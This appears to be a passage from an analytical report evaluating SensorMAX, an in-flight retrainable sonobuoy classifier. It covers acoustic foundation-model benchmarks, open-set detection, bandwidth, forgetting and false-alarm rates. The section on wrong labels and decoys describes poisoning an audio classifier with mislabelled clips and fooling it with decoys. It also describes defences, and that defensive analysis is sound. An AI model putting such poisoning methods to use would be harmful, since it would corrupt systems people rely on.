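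For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on the average energy in 128 frequency bands, without any foundation model. The table gives the share of correct answers for that baseline and ten of the networks:

| Network | Learned from | DeepShip | ShipsEar |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEATs | General audio | 65.4% | 74.0% |
| Animal2Vec | Meerkats | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| BirdMAE | Birdsong | 63.4% | 67.2% |
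| AudioMAE | General audio | 61.9% | 67.2% |
| Perch 2.0 | Birds and other animals | 61.4% | 73.2% |
| SurfPerch | Coral reefs | 57.8% | 58.9% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | Speech | 56.8% | 78.0% |
| Baseline | No earlier training | 56.4% | 48.6% |
| HuBERT | Speech | 50.1% | 32.8% |
| WavLM | Speech | 49.7% | 45.0% |
| Google Whale | Whale calls | 45.9% | 50.6% |

BEATs did best overall. It scored 65.4 per cent on DeepShip, well above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four types but only nine points above the baseline. Hummel and colleagues write that most of the networks substantially outperformed the baseline. This fits the ShipsEar results, where thirteen of the sixteen beat it, better than the DeepShip results, where ten did, four of them by less than 1.5 points. DeepShip is the more realistic test for a helicopter crew, who will usually be listening to a vessel on a later day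 than when the training recordings were made. The ShipsEar test set contains only 21 recordings, so a few unusual ones could explain Wav2Vec 2.0's lead over BEATs there.

A network trained on meerkats did better than either of the networks trained on marine life. Hummel and colleagues suggest that learning to name a fixed set of whale calls or reef sounds left the marine networks poorly suited to anything else. Bird recordings come from many places and devices, and they contain many kinds of background noise, including machinery. WavLM may have suffered because its training included removing noise from speech, while this task depends on the noise.

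Three of the networks share a design and training method but learned from different sounds, which makes them easier to compare. On DeepShip, the version trained on speech scored 50.1 per cent, the one trained on general audio 54.2 and the one trained on animal sounds 56.4. The choice of training recordings matters, but the best choice is not obvious in advance, which is a reason for caution about Lockheed Martin's claim that its model suits any sensor regardless of frequency.

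### Recognising the recording instead of the ship

Hummel and colleagues also found that ship type accounts for little of the similarity between embeddings. They had a computer sort the clips into as many groups as there were classes, using the embeddings but no labels. BEATs scored 0.13 for DeepShip and 0.22 for ShipsEar, on a scale from 0 (no agreement with the true classes) to 1 (perfect agreement).

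For each clip, they also ranked the others by how similar their embeddings were to its own. On DeepShip, a clip of the same ship type ranked above a clip of a different type 61 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the baseline and 50 per cent by chance.

When the researchers compared the groups with the recordings the clips came from, agreement rose to 0.62 on DeepShip and 0.66 on ShipsEar. Clips from the same recording ranked above others 90 per cent of the time on DeepShip and 93 per cent on ShipsEar. Some of this is expected because clips from one recording contain the same ship on the same day. But ShipsEar's background clips, which contain no ship, still formed three separate clumps, matching the three background recordings in the test. The differences between those clumps must have come from the sea or the equipment.

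The linear classifier partly solves this problem by ignoring most of the embedding. When the researchers set each number in the BEATs embeddings to zero in turn, most of the changes made no difference to accuracy, but a few reduced it severely. Grouping the clips by the classifier's scores instead of the full embeddings raised agreement with ship type to 0.36 on DeepShip and 0.42 on ShipsEar. The embeddings already contained information about ship type, but the classifier had to be trained on labelled examples to extract it.

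Hummel and colleagues shuffled the labels among the recordings and retrained the classifier to check that it had really learned about ships. Accuracy fell to 22.9 per cent on DeepShip and 44.6 per cent on ShipsEar. I find this check less persuasive than they do.

 

If most of the tugs had passed on windy days, the classifier could have learned to identify them by wind noise instead of engine noise. Shuffling the labels would reduce its accuracy in either case. The original DeepShip result is better evidence, because the classifier was right about two-thirds of the time on later recordings of mostly unfamiliar ships.

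If a helicopter crew labels ten minutes of a submarine's sound from one buoy, all the examples share the same submarine, buoy, depth and weather. A classifier trained on them could learn to recognise the buoy, depth or weather instead of the submarine. Adding examples of the same water without the submarine would help it tell the submarine apart from those conditions.

### Training on thousands of hours of ship noise

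An obvious way to improve a foundation model for this work is to train it on recordings of ships. For *ONCship*, Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026) assembled 4,521 hours of recordings from six hydrophone stations off British Columbia. They got most of their labels from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their identity, type and position by radio. When AIS showed exactly one moving ship within two kilometres of a hydrophone, they gave the recording that ship's label.

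They then trained three networks of identical design, hiding 80 per cent of the patches. One learned from 5,000 hours of general audio, one from 3,905 hours of ship noise, and one from both. The researchers left out the stations that had supplied DeepShip. With a linear classifier on top, the results were as follows:

| Learned from | DeepShip | ShipsEar |
|---|---|---|
| General audio | 61.75% | 70.40% |
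| Ship noise | 61.35% | 62.36% |
| Both | 62.45% | 76.18% |

Ship noise alone was no better than general audio on DeepShip and clearly worse on ShipsEar. Combining the two helped on both datasets, though by less than a point on DeepShip. Variety seems to matter at least as much as relevance. Hummel, Bhulai and colleagues (2026) also stress the choice of recordings in *MarineSet*. They selected 3,000 hours from 41 years of recordings by the US ocean agency NOAA, arguing that quantity alone doesn't guarantee a useful model.

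Cao and colleagues also tried adding labelled ship recordings while retraining whole networks, including BEATs. The accuracy of BEATs on DeepShip rose from 68.1 per cent to 68.9 with recordings from other hydrophones, and to 69.4 with recordings from the same ones. Repeated runs varied by two to four points, so these gains may be due to chance. If they are real, they fit the earlier finding that embeddings reflect the equipment and the place as well as the ship.

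Navies would also like to recognise individual vessels. Cao and colleagues trained a network on 50 ships, using minute-long recordings from voyages at least six hours apart. From a ten-second clip, the network identified the right ship 53 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for random guessing. The right ship was among its top five predictions nearly 70 per cent of the time.

### Why submarines are different

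The ships in these open collections are all surface ships. Navies keep submarine recordings secret, and a submerged submarine does not broadcast its identity by AIS, so researchers cannot collect labelled examples the way Cao and colleagues did. Recordings of surface warships are also scarce. The ONCship collection has about 11 hours labelled as military vessels, compared with about 660 hours of tugs.

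The published scores are therefore a poor guide to SensorMAX's accuracy. Lockheed Martin's task could be harder, because a submarine at the edge of a sonobuoy's range may be barely detectable, while a merchant ship within two kilometres of a hydrophone is loud. But picking out one known submarine may be easier than telling a tanker from a cargo ship with a similar engine. The company may also have had access to the Navy's recordings, which would be a large advantage over any university, but it has not said whether it did.

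### Asking for the evidence

An operator cannot tell from a label on a screen why the software chose it. One partial remedy is to work out which frequencies most affected the answer. Soti and colleagues did this for their small network and found that it relied heavily on very low frequencies to recognise passenger ships, and on somewhat higher ones for tugs. An operator could compare these frequencies with what is known about the ships' machinery, but would still have to work out what they meant.

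Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Evidence*, connected a sound-analysis network to a language model. Their system estimates how fast the propeller shaft is turning, the rate at which the blades pass, the frequencies of the machinery and the strength of the signal compared with the noise. It writes these estimates down before naming the type of vessel. In one example it gave a shaft rate of 1.67 hertz, a blade rate of 6.69 hertz and machinery tones at about 75 and 165 hertz, and concluded that the vessel was a cargo ship. An operator can check this reasoning by dividing the blade rate by the shaft rate, which gives four blades, and by looking for the tones, which should appear as lines on the waterfall.

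In tests with simulated vessels, the system named the vessel correctly 97.4 per cent of the time when the signal was within 5 decibels of the noise, and 86.1 per cent of the time when it was 5 to 20 decibels weaker than the noise. The researchers generated the vessels' sounds from formulas, modelled how they would travel through Korean coastal waters and added real ocean noise. They also gave each type of vessel its own range for the higher of its two main machinery tones: 115–145 hertz for fishing vessels, 145–175 for cargo ships, 175–205 for passenger ships and 220–250 for motorboats. Unlike those of real ships, these ranges do not overlap, so one tone is enough to identify the type.

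Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the written evidence affected the answer. When they replaced parts of it with false values and left the sound unchanged, accuracy fell substantially. False machinery frequencies lowered it more than any other single change. Replacing the system's estimates with the true values made almost no difference. The researchers concluded that the language model was using both the written evidence and the sound. An operator could therefore catch some mistakes by checking the evidence, but could not assume that the answer was based on it alone.

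General-purpose models cannot yet replace this kind of specialised system. Zhang and colleagues trained two existing audio-language models on the same simulated recordings, and neither named more than 28.2 per cent of the vessels correctly. They also cite UA-Bench, a test of nine such models without special training. The best model scored 13.1 per cent on the most detailed questions, compared with 7.7 per cent for guessing. Lockheed Martin has not indicated that SensorMAX explains its answers in words.

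### Sounds that match no known class

An ordinary classifier trained only on cargo ships, tankers, tugs and passenger ships will label a submarine as one of those four types. The operator may not be able to tell from the percentage beside the label that anything is wrong.

Classifiers usually produce such percentages by raising the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If a sound scores 6 for cargo ship and 3 for each of the other types, the formula gives cargo ship 87 per cent. An unfamiliar sound that scores 1 for cargo ship and −2 for each of the others fits every class badly, but cargo ship still gets 87 per cent, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores.

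One solution is to calculate a separate "unknown" score for each sound and reject the sound if its score exceeds a limit. *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation for Open-Set Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition on Recording-Ordered Streams* (2026) sets out a demanding test of this approach. The test treats three of DeepShip's ship types as known and the fourth as unknown, with each type taking a turn as the unknown. It also includes background noise and changes the simulated sensor and noise conditions without warning.

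If the limit is too strict, the software rejects familiar ships whose sound has changed slightly, but if it is too loose, the software gives familiar names to new vessels. The researchers therefore use a single score, 2AR / (A + R), where A is the share of known clips that the software accepts and names correctly and R is the share of unknown clips that it rejects. The score is 18 per cent when A is 90 per cent and R is 10 per cent, but 60 per cent when both are 60 per cent.

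Another solution is to store embeddings of known vessels and compare each new sound with them, much as face recognition compares a photograph with stored faces. If no stored embedding is close enough, the software reports an unknown vessel. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) applies this method to individual ships. Adding a vessel requires only a new stored example, not retraining. But the method depends on the quality of the embeddings, and Hummel and colleagues' results suggest that recordings of different ships on the same day could have more similar embeddings than recordings of the same ship on different days.

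Engineers can also train a classifier with "unknown" as its own class. Zhang and colleagues did this by generating artificial vessels whose combinations of propeller and machinery frequencies matched none of their four types. Given another such vessel, the system could describe its tones and label it unknown. It is difficult to choose examples that represent everything the software has never encountered, because a real submarine may differ from the known ships in ways that the artificial examples do not.

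Lockheed Martin has not said whether SensorMAX uses any of these methods. The company's account of retraining begins "when a new target is identified", which leaves open who or what identifies it. Military & Aerospace Electronics says the operators do this. If so, the software depends on a person to notice that a sound is new, and a busy operator may never check a submarine that the software has labelled a freighter with high confidence.

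## Retraining the classifier during a flight

When an operator notices an unfamiliar sound, SensorMAX can learn it in four steps, which Lockheed Martin calls capture, label, retrain and deploy. According to Laird, a change to a crew's software that goes through the usual working groups and requirements reviews takes months or years to reach the fleet.

### The four steps

Capture means collecting enough of the target's sound from the sonobuoys and passing it to the ground station. How long this takes depends mostly on the submarine. Ten unbroken minutes of sound, cut into ten-second pieces, give the operators sixty examples. If the submarine's sound fades in and out, or a freighter drowns it out for a while, they may wait half an hour for the same amount.

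Next, the operators on the ground mark the part of the sound that belongs to the target and name it. Naming it is fairly easy in an exercise, because the organisers can tell them which submarine is taking part. In war the operators would have to work it out from the tones, from intelligence reports or from a crew that had seen a periscope. Lockheed Martin has not said how long this step takes, and it is probably the least predictable of the four. The operators could save time by labelling the sound "unknown A", which would be enough for the helicopter to recognise it if it returned.

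A computer at the ground station then retrains the classifier. The company's figure of under five minutes is "per iteration". If the first result is poor, the operators have to repeat the process, perhaps with more examples.

Finally, the ground station sends what the company calls a small update packet over an encrypted link, and the helicopter's computer loads it. A weak link, security checks on the file, or waiting for someone to approve the changed model can delay this step.

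The five-minute figure covers only retraining. Naval Technology and ExecutiveBiz applied it to the whole cycle, from capture to deployment. The mistake is easy to make because the announcement gives the figure right after describing all four steps. Military & Aerospace Electronics correctly applied it to the classifier update.

The engineers' account suggests less frequent retraining. They told Laird that two or three retrainings in a four-hour flight had become routine by RIMPAC, which is one every 80 to 120 minutes. If each took five minutes, the computer would have spent no more than 15 of the 240 minutes retraining. The rest could have gone on capturing, labelling and sending, or the operators may have had nothing new to teach the classifier. It's impossible to tell which without a published time for the full cycle.

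Suppose that capturing the data takes ten minutes, labelling it another ten, retraining the classifier five and sending the update two. A submarine moving at 5 knots covers about 4 kilometres in those 27 minutes. If each buoy can detect it at 1,000 metres, as in the earlier example, it may well have left the pattern before the helicopter receives the update. The update would then help more with the next encounter, or with the second helicopter, than with the contact that prompted it. Lockheed Martin's claim that updates in flight shorten the time from detection to attack is most plausible when the crew can track the submarine by other means while it waits.

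### From carrying data by hand to sending it by radio

The project grew out of a change in how Lockheed Martin develops equipment for the Navy's helicopters. Whitfield, who retired from the Navy in 2022, described the approach to Laird in *Leveraging Training to Shape Payload Innovations* (2024). The team involves aircrew from the start and aims to go from a concept to a prototype "in a box" within 15 to 18 months. If the idea isn't working after nine months, the team can scrap it. At the end, the Navy decides whether to invest more in the prototype or shelve it. Whitfield called the helicopter a truck because it is easy to put new equipment on board and try it.

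SensorMAX had its first real test in 2024 at Resolute Hunter, an exercise the U.S. Navy runs from its air station at Fallon, Nevada, to practise gathering intelligence and using it to direct forces. Fallon is in the desert, so any flights with sonobuoys must have taken place elsewhere. The test used a training target. Whitfield later told Fabey that SensorMAX had cut the time to first detection by seven and a half minutes, and that figure probably comes from this trial. The team had expected to save about five minutes.

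To update the classifier at Resolute Hunter, the helicopter landed, someone carried its data into a secure room on a portable storage device, the team retrained the model there, and someone carried the new version back out. Whitfield said they got this down to 37 minutes with the rotors still turning. That time includes carrying the data in and the new version out, but the five minutes from RIMPAC covers only the retraining, so the two figures don't show how much faster the process became.

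The next trial was at UNITAS, a multinational naval exercise, apparently the 2025 edition. There the team sent the data over a mesh network, in which each radio can relay messages for the others, so the helicopter no longer had to land first. SensorMAX was probably one of many new systems on the exercise's networks. Rear Admiral Carlos Sardiello, who commands the US 4th Fleet, said that integrating so many autonomous and robotic systems was the hardest part of the exercise, Fabey reports in *UNITAS 25 provides lessons for integrating unmanned systems in hybrid fleet*.

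In May, the network path proved inadequate during an exercise that the engineers did not name, against what Ziemba would call only "another target". Lockheed Martin's programmers rewrote the data pipeline overnight between flights. Operators on the ground could then access the helicopter's mission computer, label its data as it came in, retrain the model and send it back while the helicopter flew. The first in-flight update may therefore have come in May, two months before RIMPAC, where the team treated the process as routine.

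Almost all the changes over these two years were in how data was moved. The engineers describe no comparable change in how the classifier learns, which suggests that retraining was already quick enough in 2024 and that the delays came from the landing and the walking.

The overnight rewrite was possible because the programmers were at the trials. "We actually bring coders with us," Ziemba told Laird. The coders also rebuilt entire operator screens overnight after hearing from aircrew who had flown with them once. This is a sensible way to develop software, but a ship in the middle of a deployment would have to make similar changes without the programmers on hand.

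### Moving data between secret networks

The secure room remained a problem even with radios, because armed forces keep information of different classifications on separate networks so that an intruder or a careless user on one cannot reach the others. A recording of a submarine is usually secret, and a classifier trained on it may be secret too. To move either between networks, the Navy needs a cross-domain solution, a device that inspects each item and lets through only what its rules permit. At Resolute Hunter, a person did this by carrying a storage device between the networks.

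Lockheed Martin went to Fuse for the device. Ziemba told Laird that this kind of networking lies outside his company's core expertise, and that the team could acquire and use Fuse's existing product faster than Lockheed Martin's own options. The supplier is probably Fuse Integration of San Diego, which has developed such equipment with Navy research money. The Navy SBIR/STTR Transition Program's *Small Space, Weight, and Power (SWaP) Multilevel Security Cross-Domain Solution* describes one of its projects. Traditional systems need a separate device for each level of classification, which is awkward on an aircraft. Fuse's design combined several levels in one rugged box, specified at 88 watts and 14.5 pounds. The Navy wanted it first for the E-2D Advanced Hawkeye, a carrier-based radar aircraft, and listed other military aircraft as possible later users.

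That box builds on an earlier Fuse product called CORE, which connects aircraft, vehicles and ships with the ground across secure and unclassified networks, according to Navy SBIR (2023). Fuse says CORE works with satellites, mesh networks and direct radio links, and can relay data between different kinds of link. If one path fails, the data may be able to take another. Lockheed Martin and its engineers have not said which Fuse product flew at RIMPAC.

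A small classifier probably also makes the inspection easier. A device can readily check that a file contains exactly 3,845 numbers, all within a reasonable range, and no hidden program, but it can't check whether the classifier will recognise the right submarine with those numbers.

### What the link can carry

The speed of the link at RIMPAC is not public, but an invented speed of 100 kilobits (100,000 bits) a second shows why it matters what the ground station sends. At that speed, one megabyte (8 million bits) takes 80 seconds to send. A foundation model with 90 million numbers, stored at two bytes each, is 180 megabytes and takes four hours, which is the length of the whole flight.

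The table extends the sum to other speeds and other things the link might carry:

| What is sent | Size | 10 kilobits/s | 100 kilobits/s | 1,000 kilobits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, five classes | 15 kB | 12 s | 1 s | 0.1 s |
| Embeddings for ten minutes of sound | 184 kB | 2.5 min | 15 s | 1.5 s |
| 100,000 retrained numbers | 400 kB | 5 min | 32 s | 3 s |
| Classifier of one megabyte | 1 MB | 13 min | 80 s | 8 s |
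| Ten minutes of sound from one buoy | 5.8 MB | 77 min | 8 min | 46 s |
| Foundation model | 180 MB | 40 h | 4 h | 24 min |

Sending the whole model would be inconvenient over a fast link and unworkable over a slow one. A simple classifier would arrive in seconds even over a slow link.

The sound can take more data to send than the new classifier. To record frequencies up to 2,400 hertz, a computer has to take at least 4,800 measurements a second. At two bytes each, ten minutes from one buoy comes to 5.8 megabytes, not counting the two directional channels. The helicopter could avoid sending most of this by running the foundation model on board and sending only the embeddings. The sixty embeddings for those ten minutes, one for every ten seconds, take up 184 kilobytes. But an operator on the ground can't listen to an embedding or look for lines in it, so choosing the right label would be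 much harder. A compromise would be to send embeddings for everything and sound for a few short stretches. Lockheed Martin has not said what its helicopters send.

The row for 100,000 numbers comes from a method that changes more than the small classifier but doesn't retrain everything. In *Parameter-efficient Dual-encoder Architecture with Differentiable Choquet Integral Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Classification*, Mohammadi, Peeples and Van Dine (2026) used two large networks, one for spectrograms and one for the raw sound wave. They froze both networks, inserted small adjustable modules inside them, and trained only those modules and the final classifiers, which together contain roughly 100,000 adjustable numbers. On recordings of merchant ships, this method beat most of the fully retrained single networks, although retraining both large networks did best of all. The US defence department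 funded the work, and one of the researchers is at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre. If a simple classifier proved too crude for submarines, the numbers from a method like this would still fit comfortably within Lockheed Martin's megabyte.

### Wrong labels and decoys

If an operator labels the sound of a fishing boat as a submarine, the retrained classifier will raise an alarm whenever a similar boat goes by. The crew should notice before long, because the bearings will keep crossing at a boat that shows up on radar. Labeling a submarine as a fishing boat is worse, because the software won't raise an alarm the next time the submarine passes, and nobody will have a reason to look for it.

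Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, measured how much harm a few wrong labels can do, using recordings of traffic at junctions in Melbourne. Of about 9,600 clips, 84 per cent are of cars and under 3 per cent are of trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck clips as "car" and trained a small network on the result. The network classified 95.7 per cent of the trucks in the test set as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent.

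Those 48 labels were only 0.5 per cent of the collection, but they were about a quarter of the trucks used in training, which makes the result less surprising. The result also rests on only three runs of one small network. But any classifier's overall score can hide damage to a rare class. If trucks make up 2.7 per cent of the test, missing every truck can lower the score by at most 2.7 points. (Dahme attributes the absence of any visible fall to ordinary variation between runs.) Submarines are rarer than trucks. If one clip in a hundred contains a submarine, a classifier that misses all of them can still score 99 per cent.

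Dahme found that scoring each class separately after every retraining exposes changed labels. Dahme also recommends digitally signing the recordings, labels and models so that nobody can alter them unnoticed between stages. Lockheed Martin says SensorMAX tracks the full "pedigree" of its data, which should serve a similar purpose. But a signature shows only that a label has not changed since someone signed it, so it does not help detect a label that was wrong by honest mistake.

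Honest mistakes are especially dangerous in flight because there are so few examples. Dahme spoiled a quarter of one class, but a ground operator who misidentifies a new contact spoils the whole class, since all sixty examples come from that contact and get the same wrong label. A second operator could label the sound independently before anyone sends an update, though this would add a few minutes. Keeping the previous classifier on the helicopter would also help, because the crew could switch back immediately if the new one performed badly.

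An opponent could also teach the software something false without access to the training data, which Dahme's imagined attacker needs. An opposing submarine's crew could release a decoy, a device that plays submarine-like sounds, and let the operators record it. If the operators label the decoy as a new type of submarine, every later decoy of that kind will trigger a high-confidence alert, and the helicopter will use up fuel and buoys on it. The first trial of SensorMAX showed that the software can learn to recognize such a device, because it learned to find a training target, which is in effect a friendly decoy.

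The crew might become suspicious if the contact moved oddly, or if its tones did not shift together when it changed speed. They could often tell a decoy from a submarine with a pulse from the helicopter's dipping sonar, because a small device returns a weaker echo than a submarine's hull, though some decoys send back an amplified one. Until a second kind of sensor confirms the contact, the safest course is to give it a provisional name and keep it out of the library that other aircraft use.

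### Learning the recording, and forgetting the rest

Even with the right label, the classifier may learn the buoy and the weather instead of the submarine. Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) show in *UniqueShip* how a test can hide this problem. They trained a network to name the type of ship using VTUAD, a public collection of ship noise cut into one-second clips. The network was right 89 per cent of the time when they split the clips at random between training and testing, which put neighbouring seconds of the same ship's passage on both sides. Its accuracy fell to 42 per cent when they kept each ship, and each day's background noise, entirely on one side.

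Ground operators in a hurry could easily repeat the first kind of test by training on fifty of their sixty examples and checking the classifier on the other ten. It would probably look excellent. A better check would use a buoy left out of the training, preferably one at a different depth. If several buoys can pick up the submarine, this check needs nothing extra. With only one buoy, the operators can at least test on a later stretch of sound and on sound from the same water after the submarine has gone.

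Recording for longer helps only a little. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of ships while keeping the hours constant raised accuracy by 2.4 to 2.6 percentage points, whereas doubling the hours from the same ships raised it by only 0.8 to 1.3. Cao and colleagues likewise argue that a bigger network can't make up for a narrow range of acoustic conditions. For a helicopter crew, this suggests that ten minutes of recording from a second encounter would help more than another ten from the first.

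Retraining can also make a network worse at recognising examples it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts the network's numbers to suit the new examples, but the network may have relied on those same numbers to recognise the old ones. After retraining on one new submarine, the software might start to misidentify types it had identified correctly that morning.

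In *Investigating catastrophic forgetting in sound event classification*, Casciotti and Mesaros (2026) tested several ways to reduce forgetting, using everyday sounds. Their network first learned 30 kinds of sound, then four batches of five more, without access to the earlier recordings. They scored it from 0 to 100 on how well it ranked the right clips above the others. With one method, which slowed changes to the most active parts of the network, scores on the earlier batches later fell by 11 to 20 points, depending on the collection of recordings and the order of the batches. When they froze everything except the final classifier and gave each new sound its own output there, scores fell by half a point or less.

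Lockheed Martin appears to use something close to the second arrangement, which is reassuring. The drawback is that a frozen network can represent a new sound only with features it has already learned. In the experiment, the frozen network scored 5 to 9 points lower on new sounds than a network trained jointly, although the other methods did worse.

Freezing the network doesn't fully remove the problem when the software has to choose a single class. For example, a freighter might score 4 for "freighter" and less for everything else. If the operators add a new submarine whose weights give that freighter a score of 5, the software will label it a submarine, even though nothing about the old classes has changed. To prevent this, the operators can mix stored examples of the old classes into each retraining. A thousand embeddings for each of twenty classes take up only about 61 megabytes and can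 stay on the ground. By holding some examples back for testing, the operators could also check every old class before sending the update.

### Different versions and lost links

When two helicopters are in the air, as at RIMPAC, one may receive an update that the other does not. The first could then report a submarine while the second reports a freighter from the same sound. The crews might think they have two contacts, or doubt the identification, when only their software versions differ. Showing a version number beside each label would make the cause clear. The ground station could also wait until both aircraft have the new file before telling them to switch.

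Retraining gets harder if two ground stations do it separately. If one station's classifier learns to recognize submarine A and the other's learns to recognize submarine B, averaging their parameters will not reliably produce a classifier that recognizes both. The stations would have to pool their examples and train again. They would also need the same foundation model, because a classifier trained on one model's embeddings does not work on another's.

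The link is easy to lose at sea. Radio waves at the frequencies used for fast links travel roughly in straight lines, so the curve of the earth blocks them. The range in kilometres is about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. A helicopter at 300 metres can reach a ground antenna 20 metres high from about 90 kilometres away. If it descends to 20 metres to lower its dipping sonar, the range drops to 37 kilometres. A satellite or another aircraft can relay the signal, but an opponent may jam it, and a crew that wants to stay hidden may prefer not to transmit.

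The classifier runs on the helicopter, so it keeps working if the link is lost. Military & Aerospace Electronics lists this ability to work without a continuous connection among the system's main features. The crew continues with the last version it received, but may wrongly assume that version is current. An incomplete file would be more serious. The usual protection is for the computer to keep the old version until it has checked that the new file is complete.

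### Learning from a Wave Glider

Range restrictions at RIMPAC kept the team from completing its live demonstration of retraining the helicopter's classifier with sound from a Wave Glider. This uncrewed craft is propelled by waves and runs its equipment on solar power. For submarine hunting it tows a line of hydrophones, according to Liquid Robotics' *Persistent, Networked Anti-Submarine Warfare (ASW)*, and it can stay at sea far longer than a helicopter can fly. A Wave Glider might record a submarine days before a helicopter arrived, so the crew could take off with a classifier already trained on that submarine's sound.

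Laird nevertheless counts the ability among the programme's more significant technical findings. The system checks and the earlier data from UNITAS are reasonable grounds for trying it. They show that the software can receive the data in a usable form, but a classifier can accept a new sensor's data and still learn little that applies to the old one.

A classifier trained on the Wave Glider's low-frequency array may well perform poorly on sonobuoy recordings, because it might never learn the higher tones that a sonobuoy picks up. The two sensors also differ in depth, background noise and frequency response. Hummel and colleagues found that embeddings of ship noise reflect the recording more than the type of ship, even within a single collection. With two such different sensors, the classifier could easily learn the characteristics of Wave Glider recordings instead of those of the vessels.

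The Wave Glider normally processes sound on board and reduces thousands of observations to short contact reports, which it sends by satellite or direct radio link. A classifier could not learn a submarine's sound from these reports. The Wave Glider would have to send recordings or embeddings instead, and even ten minutes of sound could take more than an hour to send over a slow satellite link.

The missing test would be fairly simple to run. The team could retrain the classifier using only the Wave Glider's recordings of a submarine, send it to a helicopter whose sonobuoys were picking up the same submarine, and see whether the new version identified it correctly more often than the old one did. To be sure the classifier had learned to recognize the submarine, they would also have to try it on signals from sonobuoys with no submarine nearby.

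## Judging whether the system works

The only published measurement of how well SensorMAX finds a target comes from a trial with a training target before RIMPAC. Whitfield told Fabey that the system saved seven and a half minutes, compared with an expected five, and called the result huge and a possible game changer.

### Seven and a half minutes

Whitfield did not say how long detection took without the software. If crews normally needed an hour, the software saved an eighth of the time, but if they needed ten minutes, it saved three-quarters. He also did not give the number of runs, how much the times varied, or how often the software reported a target that wasn't there. False alarms matter because software can detect submarines sooner if it is allowed to raise more of them. For example, a program that labelled every sound a submarine would detect a real one as soon as its noise reached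 a buoy.

The result also depends on when timing starts. The Navy decided to judge a new version of A-RCI, the sonar system on American submarines, by the time between the sonar displaying a target's sound and the operator identifying it. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, warned that this measure favours shorter ranges. A nearby submarine is loud, so the operator can identify it almost as soon as it appears, whereas a distant one may spend many minutes on the screen as a faint line. Because timing starts only when the sound is displayed, a sonar that never displayed the distant submarine could score better than one that did.

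Some saving is plausible, since the software can monitor every waterfall at once. The team deserves some credit for naming a figure in advance and beating it. But the saving was 50% larger than predicted, and over a few runs that difference could come from luck, such as a target happening to pass close to a buoy.

No detection times from RIMPAC are public, so nobody outside the project can check the statement that the exercise "proves" faster detection. Lockheed Martin also said that helicopters with the software detect and track threats "more effectively". Checking that claim would require further measures, such as the share of submarines found, how long the crew tracked each one, and how far its estimated position was from the true one.

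Ziemba made a narrower claim to Laird: "We've now gotten it so we're improving performance during the flight." The team could check this fairly easily by keeping the old classifier running beside the new one and comparing their results on the same sound from later in the flight. Without that comparison, the improvement could be due to the crew dropping its later buoys closer to the submarine.

### Detections and false alarms

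Two numbers describe how well a detector works at a given setting. The probability of detection is how often it reports a submarine when one is present, and the false alarm rate is how often it reports one when none is. A detector can get a perfect score on the first by always raising an alert, or on the second by never raising one, so both numbers are needed to judge it.

The classifier scores each stretch of sound, and the software raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Some freighters score higher than some faint submarines, so no threshold separates the two perfectly.

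In an invented example, the software classifies each of eight buoy feeds every ten seconds, making 8 × 6 × 60 × 4 = 11,520 decisions in a four-hour flight. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it raises about 115 false alarms, or about one every two minutes. If the operator takes half a minute to check each one, the checks take up almost an hour of the flight.

Now suppose that one ten-second window in 1,000 contains the submarine, which makes about twelve windows in the flight, and that the software catches 90 per cent of them. The operator gets about ten real alerts among 125, so only 8 per cent of the alerts are real. In general,

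share of alerts that are real = (D × p) / (D × p + F × (1 − p))

where D is the probability of detection, F is the false alarm rate and p is the share of windows that contain a submarine. Here that is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8.3 per cent.

The next table shows the effect of moving the threshold on this imaginary classifier. It assumes that the scores for windows with and without a submarine follow bell curves of the same width, with averages 3.6 standard deviations apart.

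| False alarm rate | Submarine windows caught | False alarms per flight | Real alerts per flight | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 575 | 11 | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | 115 | 10 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 12 | 8 | 41% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 1 | 5 | 82% |

Every row describes the same classifier. Its maker could truthfully advertise that it catches 98 per cent of submarine windows or that 82 per cent of its alerts are real, but the two figures come from different settings.

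A helicopter crew would probably prefer one of the lower rows, because it doesn't need an alert for every window. If the windows were independent, a classifier that caught only 46 per cent of them would miss all twelve less than once in a thousand flights. But a submarine that is too faint in one window will probably be too faint in the next, so the risk of missing all twelve is higher. False alarms also cluster. The 115 false alarms in the example could come from 115 unrelated noises or from five freighters that each set off the software repeatedly. The operator can dismiss five freighters much faster, so a useful test would count false contacts per hour as well as false windows.

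Researchers who look for dolphins in long recordings have a similar problem, because even a modest false alarm rate gives them a lot to check. *Dolphin broadband transient vocalization detection in impulsive ambient noise* (2026) therefore reports the probability of detection at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, which is already too high for a crew with eight buoys.

A test with no false alarms can still leave the false alarm rate uncertain. In a second paper, on detection, Zhang and colleagues tested their system on simulated sounds. It found all 1,440 targets and raised no false alarms in 288 samples without a target. But a system with a true false alarm rate of 1 per cent would raise no alarms in 288 independent samples about one time in eighteen. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a test needs about 3,000 target-free samples without an alarm. If each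 sample lasts ten seconds, that is more than eight hours of sound from one buoy, and a careful tester would want more because neighbouring samples are so alike.

### Why alerts look better in an exercise

The 8 per cent share of real alerts depends heavily on how few of the windows contain a submarine signal. In an exercise, the organiser sends a submarine to a known area so that crews can practise finding it. If two of the eight buoys pick it up for an hour, 720 of the 11,520 windows contain its signal, or about 6 per cent. With the same 90 per cent probability of detection and 1 per cent false alarm rate, the software raises 648 real alerts and 108 false ones. The share of real alerts rises from 8 per cent to 86 per cent, although the software has not improved.

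Military users sometimes judge equipment, reasonably, by how often its alerts turned out to be right, but the rate from an exercise does not carry over to waters where submarines are scarce. Crews who learned to trust SensorMAX in an exercise could therefore find that its alerts are right less often on patrol, where many flights may go by without a submarine.

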